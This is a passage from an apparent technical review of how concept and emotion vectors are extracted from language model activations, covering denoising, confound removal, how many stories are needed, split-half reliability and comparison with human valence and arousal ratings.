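Logistic regression also did much better than the probe did in *AxBench*. One reason may be the scoring, because the researchers tried several steering strengths for each question, counted only the best answer, and didn't rate fluency separately. This tends to raise every method's score and could hide side effects that *AxBench* penalizes. Another reason could be the training data, since one fixed instruction separates the groups much more cleanly than a concept scattered through a passage does.

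The researchers then replaced the yes-or-no labels with graded ones that record how strongly the chosen token attends to the instruction in each prompt. An instruction to be afraid of snakes should affect a question about fear more than one about the color of the sky. Graded labels raised the recursive feature machine's average to 94.8% and linear regression's to 83.5%. But for moods, the recursive feature machine's score fell slightly, from 99.0% to 96.9%. The more elaborate methods seem worthwhile for narrow concepts, such as a fear of mushrooms, but unnecessary for ordinary moods.

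### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also clean the activations before computing a vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, do this in four steps:

1. Use a trained sparse autoencoder to convert the activation for each text into feature strengths.
2. Average each feature's strength over the texts with the concept and over those without it, and keep the k features with the largest absolute difference.
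3. Set all other features to zero, rebuild the activation from the remaining ones, and add back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce.
4. Compute the difference of means, or train a probe, on the rebuilt activations.

For the difference of means, this amounts to a simple subtraction:

v′ = v − Σ Δⱼ dⱼ

The sum runs over the discarded features. Δⱼ is the difference in the average strength of feature j between the two groups, and dⱼ is the feature's direction. The procedure therefore removes many small differences and keeps the large ones. With few examples, small differences are often sampling error, so removing them may help. But a confound such as night scenes in every frightened story produces a large difference, so the procedure would keep it. The procedure is also less useful with 1,000 or more stories per concept, because the averages then contain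 little sampling error.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six concepts, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts each. Success is the increase in the percentage of responses that show the intended behavior. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features, averaging their results over the six concepts gives these figures:

| Features kept | Difference of means | Linear probe |
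|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 21.7 | 14.0 |
| 5,000 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| Best number for each concept | 25.7 | 18.3 |

The researchers report that denoising generally improves both methods, but this relies on the last row, where they chose the best number of features for each concept after seeing the results. With the same number for every concept, denoising made the probe worse in all four cases. It improved the difference of means by at most 3.6 points, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. Denoising also requires an autoencoder trained for the specific model and layer.

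### Erasing a known confound

If researchers know what the confound is, they can remove it directly. In an earlier example, every frightened scene took place at night, so the "afraid" vector was (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). Suppose we also have texts set by day and by night that are equally frightening. Their difference of means gives the direction for night, (0, 1), and projecting it out of (2, 1) leaves the correct vector, (2, 0). This is the same operation as the neutral-text projection, but the researcher decides which direction to remove.

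The extra texts must not differ in the concept itself. If the night texts are also more frightening, their direction might be (1, 1). Projecting this direction out of (2, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which contains little fear and pushes toward daytime.

A regression is safer when the original texts include some frightened scenes by day or some calm ones at night:

h = m + x v + z u + error

Here x is 1 for frightened texts and 0 for others, z is 1 for night scenes and 0 for others, and m is a constant. Fitting the equation estimates the fear vector v and the night vector u together. Unlike projection, this doesn't force them to be perpendicular, so it can preserve a real overlap between them. It fails if fear and night always occur together, because you then can't tell which of them caused the difference in activations.

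When removing a confound from activations, its difference of means is also a better choice than a probe's weights. In the table of frightened and calm texts, removing the difference of means for fear, (1, 0), would make the two groups' averages identical. Removing the probe's direction, (1, −1), would leave averages of (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a new classifier could still tell the groups apart.

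The emotion studies discussed so far used balanced topics and neutral text instead of erasing named confounds, so they don't show how much erasing them would help. Length, narrator and the share of dialogue would be good confounds to test, because a program can label them in all 205,200 stories.

### Cleaning the steered activation

Even an accurate vector can produce poor text if adding it creates an activation unlike any the language model normally computes. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) address this with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained it on one billion activations from web text to learn what ordinary activations look like. After adding a concept vector to an activation, they mix the result with random noise in equal parts and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps.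 This moves the activation back toward the normal range while keeping most of the intended change.

The method produced more fluent text at the same concept strength for 500 autoencoder features in Llama 8B, and for vectors for three personality traits in its instruction-tuned version. In a smaller Llama model, it also improved sentiment steering with a difference of means, especially when the added vector was longer than the average activation. Larger diffusion models with more training gave better results.

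However, the concept vector doesn't change, so any confound in it remains. The diffusion model might even add things that usually accompany the concept, because they make an activation look more normal. The study is most useful here as a warning about steering tests, because garbled output at high strength may come from an unrealistic activation rather than a vector that points the wrong way.

### Choosing a method

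The difference of means is a good default for steering. ReFT-r1 steered better in *AxBench*, but it is trained to find whatever vector makes the desired text more likely, so its success is weaker evidence that the model represents the concept along that direction.

For reading activations, a probe or covariance correction is worth trying when researchers have plenty of labeled texts like the ones they want to analyze. They should test it on text from another source, because a classifier can do well on its training material and fail elsewhere, as the one for characters' lasting moods did on natural documents. If they need one vector for both reading and steering, *AxBench* suggests that the simpler difference of means may be about as accurate as a probe, since the two tied there.

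The evidence is weakest for fine distinctions between emotions. Nearly every method succeeded with the moods in the 512-concept benchmark, so the benchmark can't show which method would best separate "afraid" from "nervous". A better test would apply all the methods to the same balanced stories and compare their readings and steering on text by other writers.

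## Working out how many examples are enough

Researchers have extracted emotion vectors from as few as nine stories per emotion and as many as 1,200. The number needed depends on how strongly the concept changes the activations, compared with how much the stories about it differ from each other.

### How sampling error shrinks

Let d be the vector researchers would get from an unlimited number of stories of the same kind. After subtracting the grand mean, the activation for one story is d plus an error from that story's details. T is the average squared length of this error. Averaging over N independent stories leaves d unchanged, but the errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so the expected squared length of the averaged error is T/N.

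With thousands of dimensions, the remaining error is usually almost perpendicular to d. The two then form the short sides of a right triangle, and the estimated vector is the long side. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared cosine between the estimated vector and the true one is:

cos² ≈ |d|² / (|d|² + T/N)

Here |d| is the length of d. Suppose T is 20 times |d|², so that a single story's error is about 4.5 times as long as d. With 100 stories, T/N is 0.2 |d|², so the squared cosine is 1/1.2, or .83, and the cosine is .91. Two vectors from separate sets of stories share d but not their errors, so the cosine between them equals the squared cosine in the formula.

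| Stories | Cosine with the true vector | Cosine between two vectors from separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | .56 | .31 |
| 30 | .77 | .60 |
| 100 | .91 | .83 |
| 300 | .97 | .94 |
| 1,200 | .99 | .98 |

Solving the formula for N gives the number of stories needed for a target cosine c:

N ≈ (T/|d|²) × c² / (1 − c²)

In this example, reaching a cosine of .9 takes about 85 stories, .95 takes 185 and .99 takes 985. The measurements below suggest that a ratio of 20 is realistic, though somewhat pessimistic.

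The formula leaves out error in the comparison average. This is reasonable when that average is the grand mean over 171 emotions, but a study that compares two groups of N texts has to add the variances of both groups, which roughly doubles T.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of concept vectors falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. This holds for the difference of means and for several classifiers, and their experiments with image, text, tabular and multimodal models, using 10 to 300 examples, followed the rule closely. Their proofs treat the concept examples as fixed, and their main experiments varied only the number of comparison examples. If a researcher has 50 pictures of stripes, adding more comparison pictures won't remove the error that comes from those 50.

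Wenkmann and Garreau also found that results computed from a stable vector can still be unstable. Kim and colleagues' original score counts the pictures for which moving along the concept vector makes the model more confident in a class, such as "zebra". The score's variance often stopped falling as Wenkmann and Garreau added examples. They attribute this to pictures so close to the borderline that tiny changes in the vector alter whether they are counted.

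### Estimating the error from the stories

Researchers don't know T or d, but they can estimate the cosine from their own data:

1. Divide the stories at random into two halves and compute a vector from each.
2. Take the cosine r between the two vectors.
3. Repeat with many random divisions and average r, because a single division can be lucky or unlucky.
4. Estimate the squared cosine between the full vector and the true one as 2r/(1 + r).

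The last step follows from the first formula. Each half has N/2 stories, so r is |d|²/(|d|² + 2T/N). Solving this for T/N and substituting the result gives 2r/(1 + r), which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. In the example with 100 stories, the halves would have a cosine of .71, so the formula gives .83, whose square root is the .91 in the table.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured split-half agreement for sentiment vectors in four open models. It used pairs of messages on the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed, with about 30 pairs in each half. At the last token, agreement was .74 to .87 in English, .59 to .76 in Hausa and .10 to .40 in Yoruba. For vectors built from all 60 pairs, the formula implies a cosine with the true vector of .92 to .96 in English but only .43 to .76 in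 Yoruba. The researchers caution that the formula's assumptions may not hold here, so these figures are rough.

Sixty pairs were therefore nearly enough in one language and far too few in another. Classification accuracy would have hidden the problem, because in the model with the lowest Yoruba agreement (.10), a classifier still recognized sentiment with 62.5% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

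The bootstrap is less suitable for judging a vector's direction from a small sample, because it treats the estimated vector as the truth and measures how far redrawn versions differ from it. With nine stories and T at 20 times |d|², the redrawn vectors would have a cosine of about .79 with the estimate, but the estimate would have a cosine of only .56 with the true vector. With 1,200 stories, both figures would be .99. However, the bootstrap works for any result computed from the vectors, such as a correlation with human ratings.

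### How sampling error distorts lengths and similarities

Sampling error makes estimated vectors longer. Their average squared length is |d|² + T/N, so a vector from nine stories would be about 1.8 times as long as the true one, and one from 1,200 stories would be less than 1% too long. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding examples shrank the raw difference between the two groups but improved steering. A long vector from a few examples is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the concept strongly.

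Independent errors also make different concepts look less alike than they are. The measured cosine between two vectors is roughly their true cosine multiplied by each vector's cosine with its own true version. Two emotions with a true cosine of .80 would have a measured cosine of .25 with nine stories per emotion, .67 with 100 and .79 with 1,200. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for correlations between noisy measurements.

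Researchers should therefore judge the similarity between two directions against each direction's split-half agreement, rather than against 1. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses this standard to compare a direction for the cost of false negatives with one for the cost of false positives.

The same reasoning puts a rough limit on the error in Gemma 2 27B, where the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of .987. Assuming that their errors are independent, errors much larger than 1.3% of |d|² in each vector would have made the cosine lower, even if the true vectors were identical. With 1,200 stories per emotion, T is therefore at most about 16 times |d|² for these two words.

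Distinguishing similar emotions takes far more stories. Suppose the true vectors for two near-synonyms each have length 1, and their cosine is .98. The true difference between them has a squared length of only .04, but the estimated difference contains the errors of both averages. With T at 20 and 1,200 stories per emotion, the cosine between the estimated and true differences is about .74. Reaching .95 would take about 9,300 stories per emotion.

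### Stories that share a topic

The calculation so far treats every story as independent, but in the Claude and Gemma studies the 1,200 stories for each emotion cover only 100 topics, with 12 stories each. Subtracting the grand mean doesn't remove content specific to one pairing of topic and emotion. If all 12 "afraid" stories about a letter in a used book contain a threat, they share the same error, and averaging those 12 stories doesn't reduce it.

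The effective sample size is the number of independent stories that would give the same precision:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of stories per topic, and ρ is the share of T that stories on the same topic have in common. For 100 topics with 12 stories each, and T still at 20 times |d|², the formula gives:

| Share in common (ρ) | Effective sample size | Cosine with the true vector |
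|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | .99 |
| .1 | 571 | .98 |
| .3 | 279 | .97 |
| 1 | 100 | .91 |

If ρ is .3, adding stories on the same 100 topics cannot raise the effective size above 333. Writing one story on each of 1,200 topics would give an effective size of 1,200, so for a fixed number of stories, it is better to cover more topics than to write more stories per topic.

A check on sampling error should therefore keep each topic together. A split-half test should put all the stories on a topic into the same half, as Said and colleagues did. A bootstrap should resample whole topics and use the same list of topics for every emotion, which keeps the grid balanced. Said and colleagues estimated their uncertainty with a jackknife, which leaves out one topic at a time and measures how much the result changes.

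Scherbakov and colleagues reported a cosine of .39 to .47 between vectors from eight stories per side, which implies that T is about 9 to 13 times |d|². Vectors from halves of 500 stories should then have a cosine of about .98, but the measured value was .994 to .995. The large halves may have agreed more closely than predicted because they shared topics or plot patterns, though there could be other reasons.

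The problem is worse with speech recordings. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) extracted emotion directions from Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, using 800 recordings for each emotion but only ten speakers. Vectors from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of .65 for "angry" and .60 for "happy". These values were barely higher than the cosines between different emotions, such as .60 for "angry" and "surprise".

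If we count speakers instead of recordings, the vectors from all ten speakers have a cosine of about .87 to .89 with the true ones. Reaching .99 would take roughly 130 to 165 speakers. Kuli also found that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for both. Shared errors can therefore make concepts look more alike, which is the opposite of the effect of independent errors.

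### The error that more stories can't remove

Now suppose the stories also contain a confound c that is perpendicular to d and half as long. Unlike the details of individual stories, it doesn't average out:

cos² ≈ |d|² / (|d|² + |c|² + T/N)

With T at 20 times |d|², the cosine is .83 with 100 stories and .889 with 1,200, and it can never exceed .894. The night scenes in the earlier "afraid" example were a confound of this size. Beyond 80 stories, the confound causes more error than sampling does. The split-half test can't detect the confound, so with 1,200 stories it would give an estimated cosine of .99.

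Said and colleagues found an extreme case in AfroLlama, an open model for African languages. With activations averaged over tokens, the layer with the highest agreement for Yoruba sentiment scored .943. But the sentiment vector at that layer was almost parallel to a direction that separated long messages from short ones, with a cosine of .997. They had set a limit of .15 for this overlap, and every layer of the model exceeded it.

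The form of the prompt can have a similar effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors for 36 behaviors from Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven types of prompt that differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. With 200 or more samples, vectors extracted repeatedly from the same type of prompt had cosines above .99 with each other. But vectors from different types had cosines of .07 to .86, even though the questions were the same. A vector's stability across repeated extractions therefore doesn't show that it is the direction for the behavior itself.

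For emotion vectors, the best indication of this error's size comes from Xing and colleagues' three sets of stories, which suggested that 30 to 40% of a vector's squared length is specific to its source. This would make the vector's cosine with the part shared across sources only .77 to .84. If T is 20 times |d|², sampling error alone would lower the cosine that much only in samples as small as about 30 to 50 stories.

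Averaging vectors from two writers would raise the cosine to between .87 and .91 if the writers' quirks are unrelated. A second writer is therefore likely to improve a vector more than another thousand stories from the first.

### Comparing the vectors with random groupings

Averaging always produces some vector, even from stories that have nothing in common. To see what chance would produce, researchers can shuffle the emotion labels, compute the vectors the same way and repeat this hundreds of times. With a grid of topics, they should shuffle the labels within each topic and keep the 12 stories for each pairing together. Shuffling stories individually would break up the errors shared by stories on a topic and make the random vectors too short.

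In a random group, the emotions average out along with everything else. If the stories are independent and all the emotion vectors have length |d|, the average squared length of a random group's vector is about (|d|² + T)/N. The table gives typical lengths as multiples of |d|, for T = 20|d|².

| Stories | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.10 | .46 |
| 1,200 | 1.01 | .13 |

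With nine stories, a real vector is only slightly longer than a random one, so a single emotion might not pass the test. With 100 stories, the real vector is more than twice as long as a random one.

Researchers should also compare split-half agreement with the agreement they get after shuffling the labels, to see how often strong agreement arises by chance. For random groups, the cosine between the two halves' directions is usually near zero. But if one component dominates the activations, as in Khan and colleagues' Qwen models, even random vectors lie close to a single line, so two of them can agree strongly by chance.

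The direction of a shuffled vector is less informative. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They extracted it from 128 pairs of activations in Qwen3-14B, then made 320 shuffled versions by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference. Completely random directions typically had cosines with the real vector within a few hundredths of zero. The shuffled versions' cosines with the real vector had a standard deviation of .577, and a quarter were above .5.

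Using more pairs wouldn't solve this. As the number of pairs n grows, a shuffled vector's length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but so does its component along the real vector, so the cosine between the two stays about the same. Luo, Liang and Xuan also removed the difference in length by rescaling the vectors before steering, so that each changed the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. Four shuffled vectors then had a stronger effect than the real one, and all four had a cosine above .80 with it. A shuffled-label test that ignores length can therefore make a real concept look like a chance result.

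*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler control, which averages the differences within 30 random pairs of activations from web text. Shuffling a study's own stories is a stricter comparison because the writer, genre and topics stay the same.

### Resampling the stories in Gemma

Hollowell measured sampling error in six Gemma 2 models. He redrew each emotion's 1,200 stories with replacement and recomputed all the vectors, 1,000 times per model. He then split the results into 500 pairs and compared the two tables of similarities between emotions in each pair. In every model, 95% of the pairs agreed at .9976 or higher. The standard deviation of the correlation with human ratings was .003 for valence and .009 to .023 for arousal.

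These figures cover only part of the uncertainty, because he redrew individual stories instead of topics and kept the removed neutral components fixed. In the worst case, the 12 stories for each pairing would be completely redundant, the effective sample size would be 100, and the standard deviations would be √12, or about 3.5, times as large. The standard deviation for valence would still be small, at .01, but those for arousal would be .03 to .08. The true values are probably lower, partly because redrawing single stories upsets the balance of topics, which adds variation that the full grid avoids.

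Hollowell has released the data for individual stories, so others could resample whole topics. Even with a perfect estimate from the stories, these correlations would still be uncertain because only 45 emotions were rated.

One of his analyses did separate the topics. He repeated the test that maps one model's emotion vectors to another's, taking the first model's vectors from 50 topics and the second's from the other 50. For emotions left out of the fit, the correct vector typically still ranked at or near the top in every comparison. This is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, because word counts alone were enough to identify the correct emotion in 88% of cases.

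### Why nine stories can reveal valence

Van der Ben and colleagues recovered valence from nine stories per emotion, with correlations of .72 to .83 at the best layers. In the example, vectors from so few stories have a cosine of only .56 with the true ones. These results are compatible because locating an emotion along one axis takes much less data than estimating its whole vector.

With nine stories, the errors have a squared length of 2.2|d|². If they are spread evenly over 100 directions, only about .022|d|² lies along the valence axis. If this axis accounts for 27% of the emotion vectors' squared length, as PC1 does in Gemma 2 27B, the emotions' measured positions on it would have a correlation of about .96 with their true positions. The axis is also easier to estimate than any single emotion vector because it draws on all 1,539 stories.

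The arousal axis is more vulnerable to errors, because the second component accounts for only about half as much variation as the first. If the errors are concentrated in fewer directions, they distort both axes more. Nine stories per emotion can therefore be enough to show that a model arranges emotions by pleasantness, but they are too few to produce a reliable vector for the single emotion "vindictive".

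### Agreement among the examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly steering vectors stabilize as the sample grows. For each of the same 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun compared vectors from random samples of 15 to 150 pairs of activations with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most behaviors, the cosine similarity to the 500-pair vector was above .9 with 100 pairs and above .95 with 150.

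These cosines are slightly too high, because the 500 pairs include the smaller sample and their average has some error of its own. If we correct for this, a behavior that scored exactly .95 with 150 pairs has a cosine of about .93 with the true vector, and its T is about 24 times |d|². Most behaviors scored higher, so their ratios of T to |d|² were probably lower.

The vectors settled faster for behaviors whose pairs had differences pointing in similar directions. Braun measured this agreement as the cosine between each pair's difference and the overall vector. In the notation used here, it is typically about |d|/√(|d|² + T). An agreement of .5 means that T is 3 times |d|², so 28 pairs are enough for a cosine of .95 with the true vector. An agreement of .2 means that T is 24 times |d|², so about 220 pairs are needed for the same accuracy.

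Agreement also predicts how well steering works. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer inputs for behaviors with higher agreement. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports a similar pattern in six models and 38 datasets, using the estimated ratio of |d|² to T. That ratio's correlation with steering strength was .76, or .74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

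Bas and Novak found no such relationship across 50 behaviors, with a correlation of −.05. However, they appear to have measured the difference between the groups without dividing it by the variation within them, so a behavior with a large difference would have scored high even if the variation was equally large.

Low agreement could hurt steering by making the vector inaccurate. In artificial data with a known true direction, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that their ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction (rank correlation .91). But inaccuracy probably isn't the main problem in Braun and colleagues' study, which used 250 pairs per behavior. With that many pairs, the vector has a cosine of .96 with the true average even if T is 24 times |d|².

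A more likely explanation is that some behaviors don't have a single direction that applies to every input. More examples would then give a more precise average, but the average would still describe individual cases poorly.

### Choosing a number

A pilot study can estimate how many stories an emotion needs. Suppose a researcher has 60 stories for one emotion, each on a different topic, and vectors from two halves of 30 have an average cosine of .55. T is then 30 × (1 − .55)/.55, or about 25, times |d|². A cosine of .95 with the true direction would require about 230 such stories, and .99 would require about 1,200. In a study of several emotions, the emotion with the lowest split-half agreement should determine the number.

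For a typical emotion, a few hundred stories from one writer, each on a different topic, are probably enough. After that, adding a second writer is likely to help more than adding more stories from the first. Larger sets are mainly useful for separating near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared".

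## Using many concepts at once as a check

A single emotion vector is hard to check because nobody knows in advance what its thousands of numbers should be. But 171 vectors form 14,535 pairs, and people know a good deal about how the emotions in those pairs relate. The vector for "afraid" should be close to the one for "scared" and far from the one for "serene". If the vectors were mostly noise, or their labels were mixed up, their arrangement would not match what people know.

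Sofroniew and colleagues call their results on this point a "sanity check" and say they don't find them surprising. This fairly describes what the arrangement can show.

### Near-synonyms and families

The simplest check looks at each emotion's nearest neighbors. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found these cosine similarities:

| Emotion | Closest | Also close |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | Scared (.987) | Frightened (.983), terrified (.933) |
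| Joyful | Happy (.977) | Delighted (.959), jubilant (.940) |
| Compassionate | Empathetic (.965) | Sympathetic (.950), kind (.930) |

Values this high also leave little room for independent sampling errors.

A broader check is whether the vectors for related concepts group together. Both the Claude study and the Gemma replication used k-means, which divides the vectors into a chosen number of groups (ten in both studies) so that each vector is as close as possible to its group's average. In Claude, one group contained joy, excitement and elation; another contained sadness, grief and melancholy; and a third contained anger, hostility and frustration.

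These groups look sensible, but so would almost any division that keeps near-synonyms together. K-means also starts from random points and can produce different groups each time. Hollowell ran it 50 times on the same Gemma vectors and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how well two divisions agree on which pairs of emotions to group together, with 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement. It averaged .686 across pairs of runs and was .467 for the two least similar runs.

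Gemma's families agreed with Claude's at .660 on average, almost as well as they agreed with each other. The families for joy, anger and fear matched best. For joy, 83% of the emotions that appeared in either model's family appeared in both. The boundaries of the other families are too unstable to interpret. "Infatuated", "paranoid", "embarrassed" and "bored" were among the emotions that changed families most often. This is understandable for "infatuated", which has only one close neighbor ("aroused", at .548).

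Hollowell also measured what share of each emotion's ten nearest neighbors belong to its own family. The average was 76%, with 95% for anger and 28% for a family of four words for tiredness. An emotion in a family of four can have at most three of its ten neighbors in that family, so 28% is close to the maximum of 30% and doesn't support Hollowell's conclusion that the family is loose. The astonishment family is loose, since it has twelve members and could have reached 100% but averaged 45%.

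### Two axes and human ratings

Families depend partly on the reader's judgment, so human ratings are a more objective standard. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal, and arrange them roughly in a circle on those two axes. "Excited" is pleasant and high in arousal, "serene" is pleasant and low in arousal, and "depressed" is unpleasant and low in arousal.

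The principal component calculation uses only the vectors, not the ratings, so comparing its results with the ratings is a real test. In Gemma, the first component runs from "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful" to "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened". The second runs from "playful", "outraged" and "indignant" to "nostalgic", "serene" and "depressed". The table compares the two models, with 95% intervals for Gemma.

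| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation along PC1 | About 27% | 26.7% |
| Variation along PC2 | About 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of PC1 with valence | .81 | .72 (.54 to .85) |
| Correlation of PC2 with arousal | .66 | .67 (.48 to .80) |

Sofroniew and colleagues give no intervals, but both of their correlations fall within the intervals for Gemma. The data therefore don't show that Claude's first component follows valence more closely than Gemma's does.

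To test whether chance could produce such correlations, Hollowell shuffled the ratings among the emotions 5,000 times. No shuffle matched the real correlation for either axis, which gives a p-value of about .0002. The two axes are also distinct, since Gemma's first component correlates at only −.13 with arousal and its second at −.02 with valence.

### Why 45 ratings matter more than 205,200 stories

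The ratings come from a 1977 study by the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian, in which 300 people rated 151 emotion terms. Only 45 of these terms are among the 171 emotions. Gemma's intervals are wide because they show how much the correlations would change with a different sample of 45 emotions.

The intervals imply a standard error of about .08 for both correlations. The choice of stories adds much less variation, with a standard deviation of only about .01 for valence and .035 for arousal, even in the worst case considered earlier, where the stories for each pairing of emotion and topic are completely redundant. Writing more stories would therefore barely narrow the intervals. Halving their width would take about 180 rated emotions, more than the whole list contains.

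Larger sets of ratings reduce the uncertainty. NRC-VAD covers 161 of the 171 emotions, and Hollowell found an arousal correlation of .64 with it. If the words were independent, the 95% interval would be about .54 to .72, roughly half as wide as with 45 words. The true interval is probably wider, because near-synonyms such as "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" don't provide separate evidence. The correlation also depends on which ratings are used. It was .50 with another set, by the psychologist Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues.

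A high correlation can mean little when the set of emotions is very small. Xing and colleagues repeated the test with six emotions, using 21 combinations of model and source. The median correlation between PC1 and valence was .90, higher than Claude's .81. However, two unrelated sets of six numbers correlate at .81 or more, in either direction, about one time in 20. With 45 emotions, the corresponding threshold is .29. Arousal was again weaker, with 4 of the 21 combinations correlating above .8 with at least one of two sets of ratings, compared with 14 for valence.

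### The dispute over arousal

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the first component followed valence, but no single component followed arousal well. They used GoEmotions, the collection of labeled Reddit comments, and three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 27 emotions, they averaged the last-token activations across comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments. Subtracting the neutral average doesn't explain why their result differs from Hollowell's, because they centered the 27 vectors before computing the components, which removes anything that all the vectors share.

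Sun and colleagues scored the components against the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component had a correlation of .89 with valence, but the best single component for arousal had a correlation of only .54. They then predicted the ratings with ridge regression, which combines several components and penalizes large weights. This raised the correlations to .97 for valence and .87 for arousal. With human ratings in place of the model's own, the correlation for arousal was .95. They conclude that the model does represent arousal, but across several of the smaller components.

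The high figures after regression are weaker evidence than they look, because the regression adjusts several weights to fit only 27 emotions. With ten components and no penalty, for example, even random ratings would typically give a correlation of about .6. The penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Sun and colleagues tested the fitted axes on new material by projecting the activations for 44,728 single English words onto them. The correlation with human ratings was .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. They argue that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't describe. This is plausible, but it means the test can't confirm that the arousal axis is right.

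Sun and colleagues also steered Llama along the axes and had a separate model score the resulting text from 1 to 5. Pushing toward high arousal raised the arousal score by .50 and hardly changed valence, while pushing toward low arousal lowered the arousal score by only .16. This supports their view that the direction has something to do with arousal. However, pushing toward pleasantness raised the arousal score by .49, almost as much as pushing toward high arousal did. They point out that people also tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing.

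Hollowell argues that the two studies conflict mainly because they used different numbers of emotions. The second component no longer tracked arousal in about two thirds of his random sets of 27 emotions in Gemma. The correlations had a median of .43, and the middle half ran from .19 to .65, a range that includes the .54 from Sun and colleagues. When he combined several components from the full set, as they had done, he got .89, close to their .87.

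This is partly because Gemma's second and third components account for similar shares of the variation, 13.4% and 11.6%, so a small change in the list can swap or mix them. For example, arousal might account for 13% of the variation and some other difference between emotions for 12%. Dropping a few very calm words could then reduce arousal to 11% and make it the third component, even though the model would still represent arousal exactly as before.

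The second and third components together track arousal more consistently than the second alone. At the main layer in Gemma 2 27B, their combined correlation with arousal is .75, compared with .67 for the second alone. In Hollowell's later study of six Gemma 2 models, the combined correlation stayed between .725 and .750, while the correlation for the second alone ranged from .363 to .668. Sofroniew and colleagues had also noted that arousal in Claude falls on a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

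But the number of emotions is only part of the explanation. In the six-model study, Hollowell recomputed the components using only the emotions covered by each set of ratings and recorded which component matched arousal most closely.

| Ratings | Emotions | Best component in the untuned 27B model | Models with arousal on the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Mehrabian | 45 | Third | 0 of 6 |
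| NRC-VAD, same emotions | 45 | Third | 0 of 6 |
| Warriner, nearly the same emotions | 42 | Second | 2 of 6 |
| Warriner, all available | 126 | Fourth | 2 of 6 |
| NRC-VAD, all available | 161 | Second | 5 of 6 |

The set of 126 emotions did not do much better than the set of 42, so the particular emotions and ratings evidently matter as well as the number of emotions. All of these rankings are also fragile. When Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions rated by Russell and Mehrabian, arousal landed on the second component in 25 to 36% of draws, depending on the model.

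The original disagreement could have other causes, since Sun and colleagues used different models, Reddit comments instead of stories, and the last token instead of an average. Hollowell's random subsets show that a short list is enough to produce Sun and colleagues' result in Gemma, but not that it was the cause in Llama.

Hollowell counted an axis as replicated only if it remained stable across different sets of emotions and different layers. Valence met this standard, but arousal did not, although its correlation of .67 almost exactly matched Claude's .66. It is reasonable to conclude that PC2 did not replicate as an arousal axis. It would be too harsh to conclude that Gemma doesn't represent arousal, because the second and third components together recover it fairly consistently. The result may also depend on the story corpus, since arousal correlations in two other models roughly doubled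 when van der Ben and colleagues changed the model that wrote the stories.

### How much comes from the words alone

The strongest objection to all these checks is that word meanings alone could produce the same arrangement. Stories about fear contain words such as "trembling" and "threat", and stories about joy contain words such as "laughed". A method that only averages the words in each story should therefore place "afraid" near "scared" and separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expect that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or perhaps even to the emotion words, might reveal a similar structure.

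Hollowell tested this with the vectors he had built from Gemma's token embeddings, without running any layer of the model.

| Measure | Token embeddings | Main layer |
|---|---|---|
| Valence correlation (PC1) | .479 | .720 |
| Arousal correlation (PC2) | .179 | .668 |
| Variation along PC1 | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Afraid and scared | .960 | .987 |
| Joyful and happy | .916 | .977 |
| Compassionate and empathetic | .954 | .965 |

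The families from the embeddings were also similar to those from the main layer. Their agreement was .481, slightly higher than the agreement between the two least similar runs on the main layer's own vectors. So the nearest neighbors, most of the families and a good part of the valence axis are weak evidence about what the model's layers compute.

Arousal looks like the exception, though with only 45 emotions, the correlation of .179 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.1 to .45. Larger sets of ratings give stronger evidence. Across the six Gemma 2 models, the embeddings' arousal correlation was at most .091 with NRC-VAD's ratings of 161 emotions and at most .039 with Warriner's ratings of 126.

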